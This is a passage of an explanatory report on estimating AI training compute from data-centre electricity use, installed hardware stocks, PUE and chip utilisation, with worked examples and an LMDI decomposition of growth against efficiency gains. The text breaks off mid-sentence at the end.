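# Estimating AI training compute from data-centre hardware stocks and electricity use

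## Training compute, electricity and how the two are linked

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers run text or other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs fit the data better. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), the unit used to measure training compute.

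Training compute is linked to electricity use because chips draw power to perform operations, and data centres draw additional power to cool them. Energy analysts estimate data centres' electricity use with bottom-up models. They count the equipment that is switched on (the installed base, or stock), multiply by the power each device draws, and add cooling and other overheads. Analysts can reverse this arithmetic to estimate, from a site's electricity use, how much computation a developer could have done there.

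*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training compute of a recent frontier model at around 10^26 operations, which would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one operation per person per second. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

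FLOP is a number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Chip makers advertise the peak rate. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator (a processor built for AI arithmetic), peaks at nearly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers, so a peak rate means little without its number format. The H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses a mixed collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same total peak rate, also depends on the format. The research group Epoch AI uses the 8-bit format, and its *Methodology* sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second.

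FLOP counts from different sources may also not be comparable. Hardware usually does a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Chip specifications count that as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

### Why people count it, and why they might check the count

Governments want to identify the most capable models before they are released. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for using training compute to do this. It correlates with capability, in that language models trained with more compute have tended to predict text better. A developer can estimate it before training starts. It tracks cost, so a rule based on it applies to the companies with the most money. Outsiders can also, in principle, verify it without seeing the model's design. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose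 model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. However, training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level.

A developer can calculate its model's training compute in two ways. The parameter-based method multiplies the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text) and then by six, because running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), about 6% below a more detailed count. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, the length of the run and the fraction of the peak they achieved. Outsiders seldom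 know the parameter and token counts, so they are more likely to be able to use the hardware-based method.

A compute report is a developer's own statement, to a regulator or the public, of how much compute it used in training. Public reports are scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, finds that training compute is among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Some companies now disclose less than they did before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh in 2024, but disclosed neither figure in 2025.

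Even when a developer reports its training compute, a second estimate is useful. A developer close to a legal threshold has an incentive to under-report, since a lower figure can spare it the obligations that apply above the threshold. Honest developers can also report different figures, because the two methods can give results that differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use energy consumption to estimate hardware hours, calculate compute from those hours, and compare the result with the developer's report. They describe this idea in a few sentences and do not develop it in detail.

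### Power, energy and the way from chip to building

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A watt is one joule per second, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour, or 3.6 billion joules. A site that draws 100 MW continuously for 90 days uses 216,000 MWh. An outsider can judge a site's size from its power capacity, but computation accumulates over time, so an estimate of training compute needs either energy or both power and duration.

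Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours (million MWh) in 2024, an average draw of about 22,000 MW. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts worldwide use that year at about 415 terawatt-hours, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand rose by 17% in 2025.

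Several layers of equipment between the chip and the electricity meter add to the power draw. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A server holding eight of them, along with general-purpose processors, memory and fans, is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1,275 watts per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's own rating, the ratio that Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses. Servers are mounted in racks, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that a current rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for a common rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Epoch AI assumes that network switches and other shared equipment add another 14% to the server figure, which brings the IT power per H100, meaning the power that reaches computing equipment, to about 1,450 watts.

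The rest is building overhead, mostly cooling and losses in power distribution. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, measures this overhead by dividing the facility's total energy use by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, and 1.45 for all US data centres. At a PUE of 1.145, each H100 accounts for about 1,660 watts of the building's draw, and the chip itself uses 42% of that. Epoch AI also uses a "peak PUE", the same ratio calculated from a site's power capacities instead of its energy use, and sets it at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Ordinary PUE is appropriate for estimates based on a year's electricity use, and peak PUE for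 those based on a site's capacity in megawatts.

Most of these wattages are rated power, the maximum that a maker specifies, and actual draw is usually lower. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres consume 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Idle servers still use electricity, about 20% of their rated power in Smith and colleagues' main scenario, so some of a site's energy produces no computation.

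### Two meanings of utilisation

Energy analysts and AI engineers mean different things by utilisation. In an energy model, server utilisation is how hard a server works on average, as a share of its maximum, and it determines how much power the server draws. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for servers that train AI models, averaged over idle periods, active training and periods of partial load, such as communication between machines.

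Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes to arithmetic the model needs. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because moving data through memory takes time and because some calculations must happen in a fixed order, which leaves parts of the chip idle. A server can therefore have 80% utilisation in the energy analyst's sense and 40% in the engineer's. Using the first figure in place of the second would double the estimate of training compute.

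MFU also leaves out operations that the chip performs but the model does not strictly need. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the repeated calculations. An estimate can be compared with a developer's compute report only if both count operations the same way.

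### The identity

With these terms in place, the link between electricity and training compute fits on one line:

Training compute = (facility energy × share used for the run ÷ PUE) × useful operations per joule of IT energy

Facility energy is all the energy, in joules, that the site used during the run. Multiplying it by the share gives the part that went to the training run rather than to experiments, other models or answering users' requests. Dividing by PUE removes cooling and other building loads, leaving the energy that the run's computing equipment consumed. The last term converts that energy into a number of arithmetic operations.

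The same quantity can start from the chips instead:

Training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × seconds × share used for the run

This is the hardware-based method with one more factor, the share, for cases where an outsider knows the size of a whole site but not how much of it trained the model. Where a developer reports chip-time for the run itself, the share is one. For example, OpenAI stated that it trained an early image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI multiplies the V100-days by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the chip's peak and an assumed MFU of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

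The two versions are linked by the term "useful operations per joule", which is the chips' combined peak rate times MFU, divided by the IT power they draw. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At an assumed MFU of 40%, they would have needed about 67 days of continuous running to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading models. At 1,450 watts of IT power per chip, the chips would have used some 38,000 MWh over those 67 days, or 44,000 MWh at the meter with a PUE of 1.145. In the other direction, dividing 44,000 MWh by the PUE and multiplying by this equipment's useful operations per joule (about 2.8 × 10^11 on these assumptions) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP again.

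The two estimates agree because both use the same chips, MFU and wattage, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct. An error in the wattage would change how much computation a given amount of electricity implies. If the servers drew only 80% of their rated power, the same electricity would have supported a quarter more computation.

"Share used for the run" also differs slightly, since it is a share of energy in the first version and a share of chip-time in the second. If half of a site's chips train a model at full load while the other half are mostly idle, the run accounts for half of the chip-time but well over half of the electricity.

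An outsider could look for each term in these places:

- Facility energy could come from meter readings or a developer's energy disclosures, or from a site's power capacity multiplied by hours and an average load.
- The share used for the run could come from the developer's own job records, or more loosely from estimates of how companies divide their computing among research, training and serving users, such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).
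- PUE could come from the operator's published average, for example Google's 1.09 for 2025, or from a national model like that of Smith and colleagues.
- Useful operations per joule could come from a chip's data sheet, measurements of server power and an assumed MFU.
- The number of chips could come from company statements or sales data, or from a site's IT power divided by the power per chip, in which case the capacity version is no longer independent of the electricity.
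- Peak FLOP/s comes from the maker's data sheet, once the chip and the number format are known.
- MFU could come from a developer's technical paper or from the typical range for similar runs.
- The seconds could come from a stated training period, or from the usual length of such runs.

Hardly anyone has directly argued about what this arithmetic can establish when used to check a reported figure. Three broad positions can be pieced together from work on energy forecasting, chip tracking and the verification of rules and treaties. One is that the accounts are enough to estimate a developer's training compute. Another is that they give only an upper limit, the most computation the electricity could have supported. The third is that a checker should use the developer's own counts and records instead.

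## How data-centre electricity is added up from equipment stocks

Most governments collect no separate statistics on data centres and count their electricity use with that of other commercial buildings, according to *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 publications. Analysts therefore have to estimate it. The most detailed estimates for the United States come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) covered 2014 to 2028. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues updated the report. They kept its equations, replaced much of the data on AI hardware and extended the forecast to 2030.

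### From shipments to an installed base

The model starts from purchases, which market-research firms track. Smith and colleagues take server shipments from one of these firms, IDC, which counts 5.9 million in 2024. Extending IDC's growth rates gives 10.6 million shipments in 2030. A second IDC dataset counts just over seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. Of these, 73% were graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100, and 27% were custom chips like those Google and Amazon design for their own AI work.

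The model assigns power to servers, so it next converts chip counts into server counts. A GPU server holds two, four or eight GPUs, and a rack of 72 counts as 18 servers with four each. For custom chips, the model assumes an average of six per server until 2025 and five from 2026. By this count, American data centres received more than 1.5 million accelerated servers in 2024 and will receive 4.4 million in 2030. Smith and colleagues also add AI servers that have only general-purpose processors, because these have more memory and networking than ordinary servers and use more power.

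Two equations turn yearly shipments into an installed base:

Installed base (year t) = installed base (year t − 1) + shipments (year t) − retirements (year t)

Retirements (year t) = shipments (year t − L)

L is the service life, so every server leaves the count exactly L years after it ships. Smith and colleagues set L at 5 years for servers with accelerators. For other servers, L is 4.4 years up to 2019, rises to 5.7 in 2023 and stays there. The resulting stock grows from 16.3 million servers in 2018, nearly all of them conventional, to 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million have accelerators. By 2030 the stock includes nearly 19 million AI servers, close to 40% of the total.

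Assuming a single service life leaves out wide variation between chips. Industry experts have cited lives of one to three years for some AI chips, while some operators still run accelerators more than five years old. One engineer told the Berkeley researchers that training servers may move to secondary clusters later in life, which keeps them in use longer. A chip can therefore be in the installed base without being available for a large training run.

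### From machines to electricity

The researchers then assign a wattage to each server type. They begin with rated power, taken mostly from manufacturers' specifications, and average it across the models that shipped in a given year. Forecasts need a further assumption because the ratings of future chips are unknown. IDC measures future high-end GPUs in units of Nvidia's B300 chip, based on their quantity of silicon, and Smith and colleagues assume each unit draws as much power as a B300.

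For accelerated servers, this pair of equations turns rated power into average power:

Operating power = α × rated power

Average power = (share of time operating × operating power) + (share of time idle × idle power)

Here α is the fraction of its rated power that a working server draws. The share of time operating, which energy analysts call server utilisation, is 80% for training. For inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests), the researchers assume a much lower figure that reaches only 20% in 2030. Operators must install enough servers for the busiest hours, and many of those servers are little used the rest of the time. The ratio of idle to rated power, 20%, comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. To average across all AI servers, the researchers weight training and inference by their shares of AI server power. Training's share was about 35% in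 2024 and falls to roughly 20% by 2030.

Conventional servers have a simpler equation:

Average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

This formula expands to the same weighted average of working and idle power. It has no α because it starts from the server's maximum draw instead of its rated power.

Two more equations give the annual total:

IT electricity = sum over all equipment types of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours)

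Facility electricity = IT electricity × PUE

The sum also includes storage and network devices, each type with its own stock and wattage. Networking used 4.5% of US data-centre electricity in 2024. To estimate PUE, the researchers simulate how cooling systems perform in different kinds of facility. Their national average fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, mainly because more of the load moved to efficient sites, such as those that use liquid cooling for AI servers. They project an average of 1.36 in 2030.

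### A worked example

Suppose an operator buys 1,000 AI servers in year 1, 2,000 in year 2 and 4,000 in year 3, and each server is retired after two years. All the numbers are invented, and the service life is unrealistically short so that the example includes a retirement. Each server has a rated power of 10 kilowatts but draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. It works 80% of the time, so its average power is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 kilowatts. Storage and network equipment add 0.7 kilowatts per server, which brings the total to 7.5 kilowatts, or 65.7 MWh a year. The PUE is 1.2.

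| Year | Shipments | Retirements | Installed base | IT electricity (MWh) | Facility electricity (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 65,700 | 78,840 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 197,100 | 236,520 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 394,200 | 473,040 |

With a three-year life, the first thousand servers would still be running in year 3 and the site would use a sixth more electricity. The equations also treat every server as running for the whole of the year in which it ships. If deliveries and retirements were instead spread evenly over year 3, the average stock would be 4,500 servers and the year's electricity use would be a quarter lower. This error is small when the stock changes slowly, but an AI developer's stock may double every year, which would make the error large.

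The type of work makes a bigger difference. When the same server runs inference and works 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kilowatts, less than half its average on training. Half of that comes from the time it sits idle. Raising idle power from 2 kilowatts to 3 would therefore raise the server's average by 25% on inference but only 3% on training. Idle power is one of the least certain inputs in the national model, but it hardly affects an estimate for a site that spends most of its time on training.

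### What the model gives for the United States

The model's 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2024 amount to 4.7% of US electricity consumption. The reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the forecast total, with AI servers alone using 55% of the data-centre figure before cooling. Smith and colleagues then change the inputs they trust least:

| Case | Change from the reference case | US total in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
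|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 649 | |
| Fewer accelerators | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| Shorter chip life | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
| Higher inference energy | Idle power 30% of rated power instead of 20%; inference utilisation 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% |
| All combined, low | Lowest value of every input | 521 | −19.6% |
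| All combined, high | Highest value of every input | 843 | +29.9% |

The combined cases also vary training utilisation between 75% and 85%, and the high case lengthens chip life to 5.5 years. The researchers call this a stress test because the inputs are unlikely to all reach their extremes together. The range of 521 to 843 TWh still doesn't cover all the uncertainty. The researchers hold α and PUE fixed because they say they have reliable measurements or simulations for both, and they do not model shocks such as a technical breakthrough or a shortage of grid power.

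The higher-inference case comes from conflicting advice about idle power. Some industry experts thought it could reach half of rated power in commercial AI data centres, because operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the original figure of 20%, but could not confirm that it holds once customers run the machines.

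The table also shows why it is hard to infer hardware stocks from total electricity use. The higher-inference case has the same chips as the reference case but uses 133 TWh more, so a national figure for data-centre electricity could rise by a fifth without any increase in computing hardware. A 15% cut in accelerators and a one-year cut in chip life each lower the total to nearly the same level, so an analyst could not tell from the total alone which had happened.

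### Why the past changed

The update also lowered the estimates for earlier years. Its estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range in the laboratory's previous report. That report estimated just under 180 TWh for 2023, but the update's 14% growth from 2023 to 2024 implies about 168 TWh.

Smith and colleagues give two main reasons for revising their estimate. Market data now show fewer GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 than the data they used before. They also attribute less power to inference servers, because several industry experts told them that their earlier utilisation figure of 40% was much too high. The experts agreed with one another, but the researchers still have no measurements to confirm typical utilisation.

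A revision of around 10 TWh is modest for a national total, but it is a warning for anyone checking a compute report, because the first estimate came out after the year it covered had ended, and the revision came largely from a change in the GPU count.

Forecasts vary more. In early 2025, the IEA projected that data centres in the United States would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own and attribute the gap of more than 200 TWh between the two projections to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and accelerators.

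### Five kinds of model

Not everyone estimates data-centre electricity from equipment. Kamiya and Coroamă sort the literature into five approaches:

- Bottom-up models, such as the Berkeley one, can explain why a total changes, but they need a great deal of data, much of it expensive or proprietary.
- Aggregated totals add up the electricity that companies or governments report. The data are usually good but incomplete, and they seldom show which equipment used the power.
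- Temporal proxy extrapolations take a base year and project it forwards with an indicator such as internet traffic. They are easy to produce and update, and they explain little.
- Hybrid models mix these approaches. One method can then corroborate another, though the mixture can also count the same equipment twice.
- A small remaining group uses other techniques, such as simulations of how supply, demand and constraints interact over time.

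The two reviewers each graded the studies on a six-point scale and then resolved any disagreements. Studies with the lowest grade, all of them extrapolations, estimated worldwide data-centre electricity use in 2023 at 480 to 2,000 TWh, and their base cases averaged 1,013 TWh. Estimates from all the other graded studies fell between 190 and 560 TWh. Those from studies with the second-highest grade ranged from 210 to 440 TWh and averaged 335 TWh. No global study got the highest grade, because comprehensive official data do not exist.

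In 2015, Andrae and Edler, two researchers at Huawei, extrapolated from internet traffic and assumptions about efficiency gains to project that data centres would use between 345 and 1,200 TWh in 2020. The IEA later estimated 200 to 250 TWh for that year, below the low end of that range.

The reviewers conclude that a study's modelling approach predicts its quality well. This conclusion partly follows from their method, because the approach was one of their grading criteria, and they acknowledge that the grades are subjective. However, the wide spread among the extrapolations does not depend on the grades.

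### Three routes to a global total

Kamiya and Coroamă then estimated the 2023 total in three ways. Averaging the better global studies gave the earlier figure of 335 TWh. Adding up the best national and regional estimates gave 360 TWh, with a range of 290 to 470 TWh.

The third method started from company disclosures. Sixty large operators and technology companies used a total of 320 TWh, of which the reviewers attributed about 200 to data centres. They assumed that these companies made up 70–90% of the market for very large data centres and for colocation, where operators rent space to other firms for their equipment. Scaling up the 200 TWh to cover all of that market gave 220 to 285 TWh. They then added 71 TWh for companies' own in-house data centres and 10 to 20 for everything else, which brought the total to 300 to 380 TWh. They adopted this range as their overall estimate.

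The agreement between the three routes is encouraging, but they share some inputs. The 71 TWh comes from a bottom-up study by Masanet and colleagues (2020), which found that global data-centre electricity use barely grew between 2010 and 2018. That study is also among the better global estimates in the first route, and it extends Berkeley's earlier US model to the world. The company route also needed many estimates, because most large operators report electricity use for the whole company and few disclose how much goes to data centres.

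The reviewers also checked forecasts of AI electricity use against the cost of the chips. Using 100 TWh in a year takes an average of 11.4 gigawatts, enough to run 11.4 million 1,000-watt chips continuously at full power. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost more than $340 billion. Forecasts of 700 to 900 TWh for AI in 2030 would therefore require over $2 trillion of chips, which the reviewers thought unrealistic. They expected 200 to 400 TWh worldwide.

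That judgement was soon out of date. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In Berkeley's current reference case, AI servers in the United States alone use about 357 TWh in 2030, excluding cooling. Checking a finished training run doesn't require such a forecast, because the run took place in the past.

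### Counting shipments or counting computation

The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) describes a global model built much like the Berkeley researchers' model. IDC supplies data on both the equipment stock and its operation, so an error in IDC's figures could affect both the American and the global totals. The presentation calls the historical data "quite patchy and uncertain".

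In its 2025 base case, the IEA projected that world data-centre electricity use would more than double between 2024 and 2030, to 945 TWh, with use by accelerated servers growing 30% a year and use by conventional servers growing 9%. Its later update raised the 2030 figure only slightly, to 950 TWh, although IEA data show that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

A different design comes from EDNA, a platform through which governments study the energy efficiency of networked devices. Wu and Brocklehurst (2025), in *Total Energy Model 4.0*, put computing capacity at the centre of EDNA's model:

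Computing capacity = sales × performance score

For AI chips, the performance score comes from MLPerf, a public set of benchmark tests, and is expressed relative to an H100. Dividing performance by performance per watt gives power, which is then adjusted for the difference between the chip's workload in the test and in use. The estimate adds a flat 25% to server energy for storage and networks, then applies power usage effectiveness (PUE) to include the electricity used by the rest of the building.

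For existing hardware, calculating electricity use from performance changes the estimate little. The performance score appears in both capacity and efficiency, so it cancels out and leaves sales multiplied by watts, as in a shipment model. Wu and Brocklehurst estimate that data centres worldwide used 323 TWh in 2023, including 56 TWh for AI. This total is in the lower half of the 300 to 380 TWh range, partly because they assume that AI servers last four years. With a 5.7-year life, it would be 350 TWh.

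The two designs differ in forecasting because EDNA's model projects capacity and efficiency separately. In recent trends, AI computing capacity grows by about 30% a quarter, or 2.8-fold a year, while efficiency improves by 70% a year. If those trends continue, electricity use grows by roughly two-thirds every year and the world total reaches 2,510 TWh in 2030. Wu and Brocklehurst describe this result as a hypothetical case, not a prediction, and their model sets no limit on chips, money or grid connections. Slowing capacity growth to 1.5-fold a year lowers the 2030 total to 400 TWh, while faster efficiency gains alone lower it to 1,200 TWh.

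Wu and Brocklehurst's model tracks computation in benchmark scores, which can't be compared directly with training compute. The scores come from inference tests, because the training tests had no power measurements, and they measure outputs such as words generated per second instead of FLOP. Wu and Brocklehurst say that converting between benchmark capacity and FLOP/s would take further analysis. They also found that the efficiency trend depends heavily on how analysts process the data. Their analysis shows about a tenfold improvement over a few years, while another team, which normalised the same MLPerf dataset differently, found an improvement closer to a thousandfold.

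### What the models are for

All three models were designed to inform decisions about whole sectors. The IEA points out that a data centre can be running within two to three years, while power plants and grids take longer to plan and build, so planners need totals and trends well in advance. EDNA's model lets officials test the effect of an efficiency standard or a shift from small data centres to large ones. These uses do not require knowing which company owns a server, and the equations have no term for ownership. Training appears only as a share of all AI server power in the country. The equations do not divide that share among developers or individual AI models.

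A single training run also uses very little electricity on this scale. The IEA (2025) estimated that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 42 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.042 TWh. It started from 25,000 GPUs, added the other IT equipment and cooling to reach a rated 22 megawatts, and multiplied by 14 weeks and a load factor of 84%. The largest run in its dataset, as of March 2025, used about 310 GWh. All 283 large models in the dataset, going back to 2020, used about 1,700 GWh, or about 0.1% of the electricity that the world's data centres used over those years. Kamiya and Coroamă's range for 2023 spans 80 TWh, nearly fifty times the total for all 283 models. Changes in a national or global total therefore can't show whether a developer has under-reported a run by half.

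These figures for training runs cannot be used as an independent check on compute either. Where the IEA had a model's power draw and training time, it calculated the electricity from them. For many other models it had only an estimate of training compute and inferred the electricity from that with a statistical relationship, so using the electricity to test the compute would be circular. Even the GPT-4 figure relies on a general assumption about AI servers, the 84% load factor from Berkeley's 2024 report, rather than a measurement of that run.

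An outsider can still apply the Berkeley equations to a single site if they replace the national averages with site-specific numbers. In the reference case, the average eight-GPU server in the United States draws a little over 4 kilowatts in 2026, because most of the work is inference and many servers sit idle for long periods. A server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, would average about 6.9 on training if it was busy 80% of the time and α was 0.8, as in the worked example. Dividing a training site's IT electricity by the national average would therefore overestimate its number of servers, and so its computing capacity, by a factor of about 1.7.

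## Separating growth in computing from gains in efficiency

Data centres can use more electricity because they do more computing or because each unit of computing takes more energy. Energy analysts separate these two causes with index decomposition. They write energy use as a product of factors, such as the amount of computing and the energy per unit of computing, and assign each factor a share of the change between two years.

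Researchers developed the method after the oil crisis of the 1970s, mainly to explain changes in industrial energy use, according to Yilmaz Ataman's *Index Decomposition Analysis and Energy Consumption of Turkey* (2022). The most common version today is the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), which B.W. Ang and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s. *Comparison of Odyssee methodology for the decomposition of energy consumption variation* (Lapillonne, Pollier and Sudries, 2017) lists the IEA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre among LMDI's users.

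### Turning a product into a sum

The simplest decomposition has two factors:

Energy = activity × energy per unit of activity

The analyst chooses how to measure activity. In *What Drives Energy Use?*, Benatia, Molinié and Pineau (2026) applied LMDI to US energy use per person, which fell by 12.8% between 2006 and 2022. They measured activity by floor area in buildings, value added in industry and distance driven in transport. The second factor, energy intensity, is energy divided by activity, so the equation is true by definition.

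Varying one factor at a time, with the others held at their first-year values, can give effects that don't add up to the total change. Suppose a sector uses 100 units of energy, its activity doubles and its intensity halves. Doubling activity alone adds 100 units and halving intensity alone removes 50, which suggests an increase of 50, but the sector still uses 100 units. The difference is the efficiency gain on the added activity, which neither step includes. Early studies left it as an unexplained residual.

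The residual hardly matters when changes are small. If activity rises by 5% and intensity falls by 5%, the residual is 0.25% of the original energy use. It matters much more in computing, where factors can double or halve within a year or two. An analyst can remove the residual by changing the factors in sequence, but then the answer depends on the order. Suppose energy use starts at 100 units, activity doubles and intensity halves. Activity then adds 100 units if it changes first and 50 if it changes second.

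LMDI avoids this by using logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two years:

ln(energy₂ ÷ energy₁) = ln(activity₂ ÷ activity₁) + ln(intensity₂ ÷ intensity₁)

This sum is exact, but its terms are not in units of energy. To convert them, the analyst multiplies each one by the logarithmic mean of the two energy totals, L:

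L = (energy₂ − energy₁) ÷ ln(energy₂ ÷ energy₁)

Activity effect = L × ln(activity₂ ÷ activity₁)

Intensity effect = L × ln(intensity₂ ÷ intensity₁)

The two effects add up to L × ln(energy₂ ÷ energy₁). The logarithm cancels the one in the denominator of L, leaving energy₂ − energy₁, which is the whole change. This works for any number of factors, so LMDI never has a remainder. If the two energy totals are equal, L is that total. In the example, L is 100, and the effects are +69 and −69.

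The logarithmic mean, L, is the average level of energy use over the period if energy use changes at a constant percentage rate. LMDI therefore gives the same result as adding up each factor's effect moment by moment while all the factors change at steady percentage rates. This weights growth in activity by the efficiency reached at each moment, rather than by the efficiency of the first year.

Other methods that also leave no remainder give different answers. One averages over every order of changing the factors, which gives +75 and −75 in the example. Yilmaz Ataman explains that analysts often prefer LMDI for practical reasons, such as a formula that keeps the same form for any number of factors. The energy assigned to each factor is therefore partly a matter of convention, although the ratios are the same under every method, with activity doubling and intensity halving.

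### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) gives the best-known example of efficiency gains offsetting growth in data centres. It estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, while the number of compute instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer that shares a physical server with others.

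Energy per instance therefore fell to 16% of its 2010 level, or by about 20% a year. Koomey (2020), who co-wrote the study, gives the same annual rate in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Applying LMDI to the study's published totals gives a split in terawatt-hours, which is not one of the study's own findings. L is 11 ÷ ln(205 ÷ 194), or 199.4 TWh. Multiplying by ln(6.5) gives an activity effect of +373 TWh, and the intensity effect is −362 TWh.

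Changing one factor at a time would give +1,067 TWh for activity and −162 TWh for intensity, leaving a residual of −894 TWh, more than four times the sector's entire electricity use.

Koomey lists the efficiency gains behind the result:

- PUE fell by 25%.
- Server energy intensity fell by a factor of four.
- The number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five, as operators ran more virtual machines on each server.
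- Storage drives' energy use per terabyte fell by almost a factor of ten.

These gains cannot all be multiplied together. Multiplying 6.5 by the three factors for servers and buildings (one fifth, one quarter and 0.75) would put 2018 electricity use at about 47 TWh. Server energy intensity probably means energy per unit of computing, so its fall overlaps with the gain from doing more work on each server. The storage figure applies to different equipment. Storage capacity rose 26-fold, so storage drives used more than two and a half times as much energy despite the efficiency gain.

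The published figures support splitting energy use into four factors: the number of instances, servers per instance, IT energy per server, and PUE. The number of physical servers rose by 30%, which matches 6.5 times as many instances with a fifth as many servers per instance. Dividing total energy by the number of servers and by PUE gives the average IT energy per server, including its share of storage and networks.

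| Factor | 2018 level relative to 2010 | Effect on electricity use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute instances | × 6.5 | +373 |
| Servers per instance | × 0.20 | −321 |
| IT energy per server | × 1.08 | +16 |
| PUE | × 0.75 | −57 |
| All factors | × 1.06 | +11 |

On this calculation, most of the saving came from running more instances on each server, and the average server and its supporting equipment used slightly more energy than before. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) also credits more efficient devices and the move to large cloud facilities with better cooling.

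According to Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020), the totals come from a bottom-up model whose inputs included efficiency trends. The 205 TWh estimate therefore depends partly on those trends. The LMDI split shows how much efficiency contributed within the model, but it cannot confirm that the efficiency data were right.

Other researchers estimated much higher totals. *How much energy do data centers use?*, an undated page by a co-author of a review of 258 such estimates, gives a range of 196 to 400 TWh for 2020. If the 2018 total had been 410 TWh instead of 205, the same growth in instances would imply that energy per instance fell by 13% a year instead of 20%.

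Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plateau That Never Comes* that the study and similar work helped to spread a reassuring idea that efficiency would keep total electricity use in check, although the studies were often more careful than the public story. They also point out that a low PUE does not show whether the computing load is growing. Masanet and Lei themselves warned in 2020 that demand, especially from AI, could begin to outpace efficiency gains.

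### A version for AI chips

For AI data centres, the factors can be the terms that link electricity to training compute:

Energy = computation × IT energy per operation × PUE

Computation is the number of useful operations, measured in FLOP. IT energy per operation is the inverse of useful operations per joule, so it depends on both the chips and the model FLOP utilisation (MFU) they achieve. If MFU falls on the same hardware, energy per operation usually rises.

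In an invented example, a developer's computation triples in a year, while its energy per operation falls to 0.6 times the earlier level and its PUE falls to 0.95 times. Its electricity use therefore grows from 1 TWh to 1.71 TWh, since 3 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 1.71. L is 1.323 TWh, and LMDI assigns +1.454 TWh of the change to computation, −0.676 TWh to energy per operation and −0.068 TWh to PUE.

An outsider who knows only the electricity and the PUE has to assume a value for energy per operation and work out the computation:

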